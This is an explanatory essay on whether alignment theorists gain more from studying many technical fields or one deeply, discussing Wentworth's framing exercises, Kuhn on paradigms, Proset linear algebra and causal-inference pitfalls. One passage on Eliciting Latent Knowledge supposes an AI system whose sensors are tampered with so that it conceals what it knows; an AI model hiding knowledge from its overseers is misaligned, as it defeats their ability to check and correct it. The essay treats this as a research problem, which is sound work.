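# Studying many technical fields as a source of ideas for AI alignment theory

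## What a frame is and why alignment theorists look for them in other fields

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend, even as the systems grow more capable. Some alignment theorists think new ideas in the field tend to come from people who have studied many technical subjects. When someone who has studied physics, biology, economics, control theory and perhaps a dozen other subjects meets an unfamiliar problem, it reminds them of something they already know how to think about. Other researchers put more weight on deep knowledge of a single subject, or on qualities that study doesn't provide. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding what to learn before starting, since the broadest recommended reading lists would take years to finish.

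Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a language model, test how it behaves, change the training and test again, or they look inside the network for the parts that produce a behaviour. Conceptual work begins where nobody can yet say precisely what to measure. For instance, people say that an AI system "has a goal" or "models the world", but they can't say what would have to be true of the numbers inside the network. In Daniel Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, illustrates the same difficulty with the bacterium *E. coli*, which tracks the concentration of sugar around it as it swims. If the concentration is rising, it keeps going, and if the concentration is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions,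 but their equations contain only the quantities of various molecules, and nobody has a general method for working out the goal from the equations. Conceptual researchers look for such a method using definitions and theorems.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a round bowl settles at the bottom. If you push it, it rolls about for a while, then settles there again. The bottom is a stable equilibrium, a state that a system returns to after any disturbance that is not too large.

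A little mathematics describes this. Let *x* be the marble's distance from the middle of the bowl and *k* the steepness of the sides. Let *F* be a constant sideways pull, of the kind that tilting the bowl produces. Suppose also that the bowl is full of syrup, so that the marble creeps back without overshooting, and let *c* be the drag of the syrup. Near the bottom the marble then obeys

*c* · d*x*/d*t* = *F* − *kx*

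and if it starts at *x*₀, its position at time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *F*/*k* + (*x*₀ − *F*/*k*) · e^(−*kt*/*c*).

This is a technical model, meaning a simplified, usually mathematical description of how a kind of system works. A push changes only *x*₀, whose term shrinks towards zero, while a tilt changes *F*, and the marble ends up at *F*/*k*.

Someone who understands a model can learn a frame from it, which is looser than the model's equation. A frame is a way of seeing a problem that suggests which questions to ask, which approximations to make and what to ignore. This definition follows Wentworth's *Framing Practicum*, a series of exercises whose first, in 2021, was on stable equilibrium. The stable equilibrium frame should come to mind whenever a system returns to normal after a disturbance, or stays suspiciously steady over the long run despite a lot of short-run noise.

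The number of houses on fire in a city stays near zero because firefighters bring it back down when it rises. We can picture this number as a marble in a bowl. A single house fire is then a push on the marble, which someone who cares about the long-run number can ignore. They should ask what tips the bowl, such as the materials builders use or the number of fire stations. The same question can help explain a shift in the usual number that has already happened. They should also ask whether any push could send the marble over the rim, as a fire might if it spread faster than the fire service could respond. None of this requires solving an equation, which is useful because there is no good one for house fires.

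Someone using the frame still has to judge what counts as a push, because that depends on the timescale. The price of a commodity has a short-run equilibrium, in which this month's buyers and sellers balance, and a long-run one, which is reached after businesses have opened and closed in response to the price. A new mine shifts the short-run equilibrium, but over a decade it may be part of the market's return to its long-run equilibrium.

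### Recognition and execution

The example requires two skills. Recognition is noticing, without a hint, that a known model fits a new problem, as when someone notices that a count of burning houses behaves like a marble. Execution is carrying out the calculation or proof once someone has chosen the model, which in the example means writing down the equation and solving it. University courses mostly train execution, because students already know that the exercises at the end of a chapter on linear equations are about linear equations.

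Wentworth's *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand* (2021) uses a card game called Proset to separate spotting the right model from applying it. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player has to find a group of cards in which every colour appears an even number of times. The cards can be written as a table with a column for each card and a row for each colour, with 1 where the card has the colour and 0 where it does not. A winning group is then a set of columns that add up to zero in every row, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. (A red-blue card, a blue-green card and a red-green card win together.) Anyone comfortable with linear algebra can find such sets by row reduction, a mechanical procedure for solving simultaneous equations, and will also know that a solution must exist whenever the cards outnumber the colours. Wentworth argues that the slow step for such a person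 is noticing that Proset is a linear algebra problem. He offers it as a toy example, and it favours his argument because the execution is so easy, whereas many research problems stay hard after somebody has spotted the right model.

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and most fully in a 1969 postscript, that recognition plays a large part in ordinary scientific training. Physics students, he observed, regularly report that they read a chapter and understood it perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. They usually overcome this difficulty by finding a way to see the problem as like one they have already met. Kuhn thought working scientists proceed in much the same way. Galileo learned to see a ball that rolls down one slope and up another as a pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as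 a collection of Galileo's pendulums bound together. Daniel Bernoulli found how to make water flowing out of a tank resemble Huygens's pendulum, which gave him the speed of the jet. Because these problems all belong to mechanics, the sequence is good evidence that scientists borrow from their own field, but it doesn't show how often they succeed in borrowing between fields as far apart as economics and neural networks.

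A frame can also be useful before it provides a method. *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, another of Wentworth's essays, uses the example of information theory, which Claude Shannon invented at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company. The theory immediately gave engineers a new way to think about the telephone network, with the content of a message separated from the kind of signal that carries it. It did not give them a method for running more calls through the same wires, and practical compression algorithms came later.

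### A field without shared foundations

Alignment theorists who look for frames often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of success. The word comes from Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. His main example of a field without a paradigm is the study of light before Newton, when no single view of its nature had won general acceptance from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century. Some writers thought that bodies gave off particles of light, others that light was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that something came out of the eye and acted on the medium. Each school concentrated on the phenomena that its own theory explained best, and made special adjustments to cover the rest or left it for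 later. Every author had to start again from the foundations, and wrote as much against rival schools as about light. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their findings, but he still calls the sum of their efforts "something less than science".

Collecting more facts does not solve this, on Kuhn's account, because without some prior body of belief all the facts look equally relevant. Early writers on electricity recorded that chaff flies towards a rubbed glass rod, but almost none of them mentioned that it bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical. If the necessary beliefs are not already implicit in the facts, they have to come from outside, and Kuhn suggests they might come from the prevailing metaphysics, personal or historical accident, or another science. Some experimenters of the early eighteenth century thought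 of electricity as a fluid, so several of them tried to bottle it. This led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than any other argument to win the field over to his theory.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage on optics and applies it to alignment, where he says "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems". He considers finding those frames a central part of the job and expects many to come from other fields, because alignment's own frames have not been enough.

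Many alignment researchers would not recognise their work in this description. The best-argued dissent concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it computes what it does. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that this branch already has a paradigm, has had two "waves" of work within it, and has recently entered a crisis. Kuhn used "crisis" to mean a field's shared sense that something has gone wrong, which is possible only if the field already had shared expectations. Experimenters outside interpretability also often use the same kinds of model, standard training methods and common benchmarks to compare results across teams. A newcomer to such a project can learn the frame from colleagues and will spend most of the day carrying out the work.

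An earlier essay, *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, takes the opposite view. Investigators studying a physical system might find a quantity that rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separate pockets of different gases mix. They might well conclude that it stands for two unrelated things, whereas a physicist would recognise it as entropy. The investigators have adequate instruments but lack the concept. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because Kuhn revised the point in 1969. He decided that the early schools also had paradigms, and that a field matures when it gets a better kind, one that picks out challenging puzzles and supplies clues to their solution. By that standard, a branch of alignment can have settled methods and still lack the ideas it most needs.

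Wentworth has moved some way towards the critics on the facts, though he is still unhappy with the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), his post-mortem on the field, he grants that there has been "some degree of paradigm formation". But he complains that most researchers have settled on problems that are easy to make progress on, like a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. One reviewer of the post answered that much of this is a correct preference for tractable problems, and that Wentworth was mostly expressing a taste for physics-style research. The question about breadth makes sense whichever side is right, because Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) recommends its long list of subjects to people who want to do "fairly theoretical work" of the kind he does, not to everyone. Researchers who run experiments with established methods need it much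 less.

### John Wentworth and the main positions

Wentworth's career follows the pattern he recommends, and he acknowledges in the *Study Guide* that researchers' advice on entering the field tends to match the paths they happened to take themselves. He studied at Harvey Mudd College, a science and engineering college in California, and did not go to graduate school. He worked as a data scientist until late 2018 and received his first grant for alignment research about a year later. Most of his writing appears on LessWrong, a forum where much of alignment theory is first published. The essay with the Proset example came out in April 2021, the framing exercises began that August, and the *Study Guide* and the advice on independent research followed within two weeks of each other in November. The post-mortem came out in December 2024.

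Wentworth's current research is an example of a borrowed model in use. *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly updates, concerns "natural abstraction", the idea that the structure of the world makes certain summaries of it useful to any kind of mind. His standard illustration is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so after a short time nobody, human or machine, can predict anything from the details. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are still useful. This is textbook physics, and Wentworth hopes to find similar laws for the concepts that form inside neural networks, though he says much of the theory is still missing.

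Alignment researchers hold roughly three positions on where a theorist's frames should come from. Advocates of breadth want theorists to learn many fields, each well enough to recognise where its models apply, and so build up a large library of technical models that a new problem might call to mind. Advocates of depth expect the most valuable shifts of perspective to come only to people who have gone well past the basics of one field, far enough to extend its theory and know where it fails. Others think that curiosity, research taste and similar qualities matter more than any choice of what to study.

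## The case for breadth

In *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand*, Wentworth begins the argument for breadth by dividing technical problems into those that people basically understand and those they don't. He puts bridges, GPS satellites and mobile phone networks in the first group. A bridge may need thousands of workers and dozens of specialisms, but people are confident that enough money and effort will produce one. He puts fusion power, cancer, high-temperature superconductors and neural networks in the second group, where more of the same work might never succeed. He claims that a person can specialise in problems nobody understands, whatever their field, much as someone else specialises in bridges.

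### The argument in steps

Seven months later, Wentworth's *Study Guide* turned this claim into advice about what to learn. Together, the two essays make roughly this argument.

1. A problem nobody understands is one that the tools of its own field have failed to solve. *(True by definition.)*
2. The missing tools must therefore come from somewhere else. *(Follows from the definition if "somewhere else" means anywhere outside the field's present stock of tools. Empirical if it means another existing field.)*
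3. Nobody knows in advance which field will supply them. *(Empirical.)*
4. The first exposure or two to a field provides most of its frames. *(Empirical.)*
5. People who have a frame will often notice when it fits, and can look up the details afterwards. *(Empirical.)*

The conclusion is that a theorist with limited time should build a large, shallow library of models rather than a small, deep one.

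The case for breadth applies only to problems whose existing tools are inadequate, and somebody still has to show that a given problem is one of them. This is difficult because, from the outside, inadequate tools look much like tools that need more work. Neural networks did poorly on most practical tasks for decades, then improved largely because more data and computing power became available. A researcher who decided in 1995 that the field's own tools had failed, and turned to economics for better ones, would have looked in the wrong place. Alignment researchers who run experiments with established methods think their tools also need more work rather than replacement. If they are right, the case for breadth doesn't apply to their part of the field.

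### Another field or a new idea

Suppose existing models of hot plasma are not good enough for fusion power. Plasma physicists already know those models, so Wentworth reasons that anyone who hopes to find a better approach before they do needs some skill they lack, and must have learned it in a different subject. This is a good explanation of what could give an outsider an advantage over the specialists, but it doesn't show where the better approach itself will come from.

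In the *Study Guide*, Wentworth makes the stronger claim that problems of this kind "rely heavily on bringing in frames and tools from other fields". He reasons that the field's own tools would otherwise have been enough to solve them. His conclusion doesn't follow, because the missing idea might not exist yet in any field.

TsviBT, a LessWrong writer who has done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects alignment to need ideas of that sort. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), TsviBT tells newcomers that they will have to "gain new concepts", because many aspects of minds are alien to anything people currently know how to think about. TsviBT adds that those who discuss only what is neatly empirical or mathematical will be "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight". Wentworth had used the same image to criticize researchers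 who choose easy experiments. TsviBT's version could also apply to a theorist who works on whichever part of alignment fits a textbook model. In the comments, TsviBT calls the underlying position "basically just a guess about methodology".

Sometimes, though, the missing tool is in another field. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians long believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced in *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that one of its internal models had proved them wrong by finding an infinite family of better arrangements. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone in AI*,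 the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin puts the gain at roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, whereas Erdős had conjectured that almost no gain was possible. Once the connection between the fields was known, other people could use it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* describes how Sawin soon found a better construction by the same approach, and how he, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues solved another of Erdős's problems with similar techniques.

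This is good evidence that a field can overlook a useful tool from a neighboring field for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence about alignment. Erdős had asked a precise question, so anyone who borrowed a tool could check whether it worked. Much of the difficulty in alignment theory is that nobody has stated the question precisely. The two fields were also fairly close, since Erdős's own analysis of the grid already used some number theory.

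Wentworth thinks teachers oversell abstract algebra and topology, because the insights these subjects offer into most practical problems are either irrelevant or easy to notice in some other way. The example of algebraic number theory is awkward for this part of his advice, since that field is built on abstract algebra. Wentworth could fairly reply that pure mathematics ought to help with problems in pure mathematics, but the example still supports his premise that nobody knows in advance which field will be useful.

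Borrowing and invention also overlap. Information theory, which Wentworth uses to show what a good frame can do, was new when Shannon published it in 1948, so telephone engineers could not have borrowed it from another field. But Shannon built it out of probability theory, and his central formula has the same form as the physicists' formula for entropy. Breadth can therefore help even when a problem needs a new idea, by supplying concepts to build it from. The example gives less support to studying those fields shallowly, because someone who wants to build a new theory out of probability has to know probability thoroughly.

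### Proset, worked in full

Much of the work in Proset is mechanical once somebody has noticed that the game is a linear algebra problem, as a small version with four colours and five cards shows. The player again needs a group of cards with an even number of dots of every colour. A 1 in the table means that the card has that colour.

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 | Card 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
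| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let *x*₁ be 1 if the player takes card 1 and 0 if not, and similarly for the other cards. Red appears on cards 1, 3 and 5, so the number of red dots the player takes is *x*₁ + *x*₃ + *x*₅, and this has to be even. In arithmetic mod 2, which records only whether a number is even (0) or odd (1), the four colours give four equations:

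- red: *x*₁ + *x*₃ + *x*₅ = 0
- blue: *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₄ = 0
- green: *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 0
- yellow: *x*₃ + *x*₄ = 0

Row reduction means adding one row to another so that unknowns cancel. Any unknown in both rows cancels because 1 + 1 = 0.

1. Add the red row to the blue row. The *x*₁ cancels, which leaves *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ = 0.
2. Add this new row to the green row. Now *x*₂ and *x*₃ cancel, which leaves *x*₄ + *x*₅ = 0.
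3. Add that result to the yellow row, which gives *x*₃ + *x*₅ = 0.
4. Add *x*₃ + *x*₅ = 0 to the original green row, which gives *x*₂ + *x*₅ = 0, and to the red row, which gives *x*₁ = 0.

The table has now become:

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 | Card 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂ + *x*₅ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₃ + *x*₅ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
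| *x*₄ + *x*₅ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To win, the player must leave card 1 and either take cards 2, 3, 4 and 5 together or leave them all. The rules forbid taking nothing, so the player must take all four. Red is then on cards 3 and 5, blue on 2 and 4, green on 2 and 3, and yellow on 3 and 4. The reduction shows that this is the only winning group among the 31 possible ones.

Four equations can determine at most four unknowns, so with five cards at least one unknown stays free and a winning group must exist. The real game has six colours, so seven cards always contain a winning group. *Socks a matching game based on an additive combinatorics problem* (Kun, 2023) proves the same result by counting, for a version with socks in place of dots. Seven cards form 127 different groups, but these can have only 64 different totals, so two groups must share a total. Combining those two groups and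 removing any card that is in both leaves a winning group, because the equal totals cancel. *Card Games Unveiled* (Byrapuram, Choi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a winning group that contains no smaller one can have any size from three to seven cards.

Linear algebra saves more work as the game grows. With 100 colours and 101 cards, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ groups to try, but row reduction takes only about a million single-digit additions. Yet nothing printed on the cards suggests equations. Somebody has to think of writing each card as a column and treating "even" as zero before a computer or a patient student can do the rest.

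Wentworth thinks he recognised the problem because he had tried linear algebra on harder ones, including choosing investments that don't rise and fall together and factoring large integers. He concludes that when the slow step is noticing which technique applies, a person needn't be good at the technique, because they can look it up.

Proset is an unusually favourable example for this conclusion. Kun traces the game to a 2003 mathematics paper by Benjamin Lent Davis and Diane Maclagan, whose version used symbols and fonts that some students at a mathematics camp replaced with coloured dots. The linear algebra fits perfectly because mathematicians built the game out of it. Problems like cancer and alignment weren't designed around a textbook model, so a borrowed model is likely to fit them only in part. Whoever borrows it then has to work out where it fails, which is hard to do after only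 skimming the relevant chapter.

Recognition is also useful only for some purposes. Wentworth asked how to program an efficient solver, and linear algebra is exactly right for that. Kun knows the theorem but reports that it doesn't help him win, because players need to find a group by eye before anyone else does.

### How many fields, and how deep

The *Study Guide* has four principles for choosing what to study: prefer breadth to depth, practise carrying concepts from one area to another, be able to model anything, and study a lot. Wentworth defends breadth by appealing to diminishing returns. Students learn a subject's questions and tools from their first exposure or two. They may forget the details, but they will know there is something to look up.

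"Be able to model anything" is a rule for choosing the next subject. A student following it picks a field with good tools for describing some kind of system that the student couldn't describe mathematically even in principle. Wentworth gives two reasons for the rule. The first is that the obviously relevant tools have already failed, so a student has to look at subjects with no obvious connection to the problem. The second is that intuitions about a problem often come from a quite different system, and nobody can predict which. A person who can model almost anything can turn such an intuition into equations. A course in differential equations took Wentworth from knowing how to model a few scattered things to being aware of only a few that he couldn't model.

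His own education supports the premise that useful fields are hard to pick in advance. As an undergraduate, he was already looking for widely useful subjects, but he never took statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. He calls this probably his biggest mistake as an undergraduate, since the field became a continuing source of key ideas for him.

His own education fits less well with the premise that first exposures provide most of the frames. Linear algebra, the subject behind the Proset example, took him "many passes to learn well". He read three textbooks and took two courses in it, then two more in linear systems. He also warns that a first course will probably be very abstract and won't contain good examples of its uses. If so, a student who stops after one course may know how to row-reduce a matrix and still lack the frame. The premise is more believable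 for subjects such as economics, where the first course is full of applications.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each field a researcher knows has a 5 percent chance of providing the key to a given problem, and that the fields succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of *n* fields helps is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three values of *n*, followed by two less favourable cases. In the first, fields come in families of five so similar that either all of a family helps or none of it does. In the second, half of all problems need a wholly new idea, so no existing field helps, and each field has a 10 percent chance of helping with the other half. The average chance per field is 5 percent in every case.

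| Fields known | Pairs of fields | Independent fields | Families of five | Half of problems need a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 23% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 45 | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 20 | 190 | 64% | 19% | 44% |

*(Illustrative numbers, not estimates.)*

If the fields are independent, learning twenty instead of five nearly triples the chance of success. If the twenty fields fall into four families of similar subjects, the researcher has in effect learned only four, and would have done better to choose less similar ones. If half of all problems need a new idea, no amount of reading gets the chance above 50 percent. None of the columns shows a threshold number of fields at which the knowledge suddenly becomes useful. This agrees with Wentworth's remark that his list is "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that a reader who covers a quarter of it still benefits.

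The same arithmetic gives a rough test for depth against breadth. Suppose a researcher could learn either five fields deeply or twenty shallowly in the same number of years, and each deeply known field has the 5 percent chance. If the fields are independent, the twenty shallow ones are better as long as each has a chance above about 1.3 percent, roughly a quarter as high. Wentworth presumably thinks a first exposure to a field gives a chance well above that, though his experience with linear algebra suggests that some subjects need deeper study.

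### Rare combinations

The table counts pairs of fields because Wentworth has a separate argument for breadth, based on what other people have already tried. He first applied it to careers in general, in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019). Easy ways to gain money or status tend not to last, because somebody takes them. You could avoid this problem by becoming the best in the world at something, but that is very hard to do with a single skill.

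Becoming the best in the world at a combination of two fields is much easier than becoming the best at one. Few people can become a leading expert in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, or in macroeconomic modelling. But somebody who is fairly good at each may be on what economists call the Pareto frontier, meaning that no one else is at least as good at both skills and better at one of them. That person may be the best qualified in the world for a problem that needs both.

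Wentworth names two limits on the value of combining skills. A person whose rivals have similar mixes of skills is best placed for only a narrow range of problems. This happens, for example, when one rival is slightly better at statistics and slightly worse at the biology of ageing, and another is the reverse. The combination must also be useful for problems worth solving, and many people could be unbeaten at table tennis and sprinting taken together without gaining much from it.

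He expects the supply of good combinations to last because so many combinations are possible. With 100 specialties, he counts 10,000 pairs and a million triples. Those figures include repeats, but even the 4,950 distinct pairs and 161,700 distinct triples far outnumber the specialties.

Wentworth applies this to alignment in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He cites a remark by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who set out in a direction nobody has tried end up in the most obvious one, which everyone has tried. Newcomers who know programming and some machine learning, and who read the same blogs as the rest of the field, will tend to have the same ideas too. Wentworth advises them to use whatever they know that others in the field don't. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he suggests evolutionary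 biology and user interface design as other good sources. An unusual background may also help someone notice an important problem the field has overlooked, which he considers just as valuable as a new approach to a familiar one.

Combinations of knowledge quickly become rare. In a field of 1,000 researchers where one in twenty knows statistical mechanics and one in twenty knows systems biology, only two or three people would know both if the two were unrelated. If half of those who knew one also knew the other, there would be 25 such people, and it would be much more likely that one of them had already had the idea. (These numbers are also illustrative.) As with the size of the library, the benefit is greater when the subjects don't usually go together.

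An idea that draws on a rare combination of fields is less likely to have been tried, but it isn't more likely to work. Most untried combinations are probably untried for good reason. The argument for breadth is strongest in a young field, where even fairly obvious combinations may still be untried. It may be getting weaker, because a language model learns from the literature of almost every field at once. The unit distance result suggests that models may now find connections that few people have the background to see.

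In *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom* (2024), the LessWrong writer Screwtape points out that if hardly anybody has a given combination of skills, problems that need it stay unsolved, even when each part would be easy for someone in the right field. Teams can solve some of these problems, but Screwtape thinks a person with both skills has advantages, especially in noticing that a problem would be easy with the two combined. People with business training often misjudge what software can do, and programmers misjudge what customers would pay for. If the same holds in research, collaborators can supply a missing method only after someone has realised that they need it.

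### Why physicists see footholds

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, Wentworth argued for breadth by pointing to the people he thought could make progress. He imagines a newcomer working on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its sensors give a false picture. She sees that sensor tampering could make some failures undetectable and wonders whether any solution could do without accurate sensor readings. She can't see anywhere to start, and within seconds she returns to an easier question. Wentworth reports that physicists who have grasped the hard parts tend to "immediately see footholds", referring to people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference. He puts the necessary level at roughly that of a physics postdoc.

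In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that the hard parts of alignment require the kind of intelligence that physics departments select for. Wentworth replied that raw ability is necessary and that physicists have a lot of it, but that he had chosen them mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He explained that people usually see a way to start on a problem because their background is broad enough for it to resemble something they know, and they can then try the tools that work there.

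This observation supports the argument for breadth, but it is one person's impression of people who had chosen to attend a theory conference, and other researchers dispute much of the post-mortem. Seeing a way to start on the problem is also far from solving it. Physics selects for ability as well as teaching a lot of mathematics, so the success of physicists can't show which of the two matters. A fairer comparison would be between physicists and equally able people who spent the same years studying something narrower.

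Wentworth adds in the post-mortem that he has tried to train people and now believes nothing can substitute for years of technical study. Spending those years on many subjects rather than one would fit the idea that a first exposure provides most of a field's frames. Twenty one-semester courses, at four per semester, take two and a half years. On this reading, a physics education helps because it introduces students to a lot of mathematics and makes them use it on many kinds of system. Wentworth thinks motivated people could in principle get most of that by studying on their own.

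## The case for depth and the case for other qualities

Wentworth's physicists also fit the argument for depth. A physics postdoc has taken a wide range of courses, but has then spent about five years on one narrow subject and added something new to it. If postdocs see ways into alignment problems that recent graduates miss, the doctorate may have helped them more than the courses did. Wentworth has no doctorate, so his own career is evidence for the courses, but it is only one case.

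### What people learn by going deep

Shallow study can leave a student remembering the wrong part of a model. Someone who has met stable equilibrium once, in a lecture about a marble in a bowl, may remember the bowl but forget why the marble comes back. They will then recognize the model in another bowl but not when they read about house fires. A commenter on the *Study Guide* adds that people who only look at the basics also practice ignoring details, which may not be a habit they want.

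The commenter still accepts most of Wentworth's advice, but would pick one small topic, or at most two or three, and study it in extreme depth. The commenter reports that past a certain point, the boundaries of a topic start to warp and the whole subject looks different. The main example is formal grammars, the rules computer scientists use to define which strings of symbols are legal in a language.

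Theorists classify grammars by the memory a machine needs to check them. A regular grammar needs only a fixed amount, however long the input. Matching brackets need more. Suppose a machine with *k* internal states reads a row of opening brackets and must then check for the same number of closing ones. There are *k* + 1 counts from 0 to *k*, so two of them must leave the machine in the same state. It then treats those two rows alike, so it will accept the wrong number of closing brackets for one of them. To get this right, a machine needs a stack, a pile where it adds a marker for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Grammars that a machine can check with a stack are context-free. Context-sensitive grammars can require memory that the machine reads and rewrites in any order.

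The commenter applies this to computer security. A program that opens an image or a document is such a machine and the file is its input, so whoever writes the file is in effect programming that machine. If the file format is context-free but not regular, an attacker has indirect access to some kind of stack. If the format is context-sensitive, the attacker can program the machine almost freely. The format's grammar type gives a quick estimate of how exploitable the program is.

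Another of the commenter's examples is a machine-code routine that was too long for the space available. There are *c*ᵃᵇ possible functions that take two inputs, with *a* and *b* possible values respectively, and return one of *c* results. Since *c*ᵃᵇ = (*c*ᵇ)ᵃ, a programmer can treat any such function as a table with *a* entries, each a function of the second input alone. The commenter used this kind of algebra to split the routine into a table of small functions and a simple outer function that chose between them, and the result barely fitted.

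Advocates of breadth can fairly reply to the grammar example that a first course on the theory of computation covers the link between grammars and machines, so a student who stops there has already met the frame. The insight came from applying it to computer security, the kind of transfer Wentworth wants people to practise. But plenty of students pass that course without thinking of a file as a program. Deep study seems to have given the commenter the habit of seeing every input that way, so depth may improve recognition as well as execution.

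Another reader of the *Study Guide*, who knows a good deal of pure mathematics, gives a more mixed account. This reader kept a few ideas from abstract algebra, such as that a symmetry is whatever stays the same under certain operations, but has no use for the Sylow theorems, a staple of the course. The same was largely true of topology and analysis, and the reader wishes somebody would write a book that collects only the useful concepts from many fields. This supports Wentworth's view that a subject contains only a few frames. However, the reader had to meet one of these ideas in several places before it became a general concept, and says that the usual teaching often doesn't emphasise them. A student new to a subject may therefore not know which ideas to keep.

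### When a borrowed model fails

A borrowed model is dangerous to someone who can't tell when its assumptions fail. Wentworth supplied an example by accident. He writes in the *Study Guide* that people can deduce causes from correlations as long as they have more than two variables, and a commenter objected that this is incorrect without further assumptions. The commenter's counterexample has a hidden quantity *H* that affects both *B* and *C*, while *B* also affects *C*. To put numbers on it, let *U* and *V* be random noise, independent of *H* and of each other, and let *H*, *U* and *V* each have variance 1. Then take

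*B* = *H* + *U*

*C* = *B* − 2*H* + *V*

Raising *B* by one unit raises *C* by one unit, so *B* is certainly a cause of *C*. But substituting the first equation into the second gives *C* = *U* − *H* + *V*. The covariance of *B* and *C*, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together, is then

Cov(*H* + *U*, *U* − *H* + *V*) = Var(*U*) − Var(*H*) = 1 − 1 = 0.

An investigator who measured only *B* and *C* would find no correlation and might conclude that neither affects the other. Methods for inferring causes usually assume that effects never cancel exactly like this, which is called faithfulness. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. For example, if the 2 were 1.9, the covariance would be 0.1 instead of zero.

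The commenter notes that this defence fails when some process pushes the correlation towards zero. A good thermostat, for example, runs the heating harder on cold days, so the room stays at about 20 degrees and its temperature hardly correlates with the heating, even though the heating keeps it warm. Alignment theorists should worry about this more than most people, because systems that pursue goals often hold something steady. A theorist who had learned only the one-line summary of causal inference could go wrong when using it to study such systems.

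A supporter of breadth can answer that textbooks discuss faithfulness, and that anyone who knows the method exists can look up its conditions before relying on it. Wentworth also recommends more depth than his slogan suggests, telling readers that they "definitely need more depth" on causality than a popular introduction provides. But looking up conditions works only for someone who suspects they exist, and the summary gives no hint of them.

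A case from economics went better. Wentworth recommends dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which describe an economy as a set of rational agents whose plans fit together over time despite random shocks. A commenter warned that economists including Robert Solow, Paul Romer and Joseph Stiglitz are sceptical of them. The common version treats the whole population as one representative agent, so it does badly when differences between people matter, or when people are far from perfectly rational. Wentworth replied that he wanted the mathematics for describing any collection of agents, perhaps including the parts of a single mind, and that he normally lets the agents differ in both preferences and beliefs. He had already changed one of the assumptions that worried the commenter, which required going well beyond a first exposure to economics.

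### What experimental researchers advise

Experimental alignment researchers rarely tell newcomers to study twenty fields. In September 2025 a leading mentor in mechanistic interpretability advised them to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, building a small language model from scratch and learning a few core techniques well enough to program them. One is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see what changes. Newcomers should then spend a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each before moving on to longer ones in sprints of a week or two, expecting to drop most of them. The mentor argues that people discover what they need to learn by doing research, not by reading papers for months.

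This advice favours early specialisation partly because interpretability changes quickly. The mentor warned that a line of work might be popular for about a year before researchers found its limits, and that the knowledge of people who followed the field from outside often lagged behind. Models that reason at length before answering had also undermined many standard techniques, which researchers had designed to study a single pass through the network. Somebody who had learned the field's ways of thinking two years earlier and then left for biology would have found some of them out of date on returning.

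Breadth takes longer. Wentworth estimates that most of the material in the *Study Guide* took him five or six years, starting in high school, and doubts that better organisation could save more than a year or two without much better textbooks. One reader objected that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time, and recommended finding an established mentor who could say what to learn next. Another reported four years later that they had studied roughly that curriculum and found it very useful for modelling the world, but said it remained to be seen whether it helped them improve the world.

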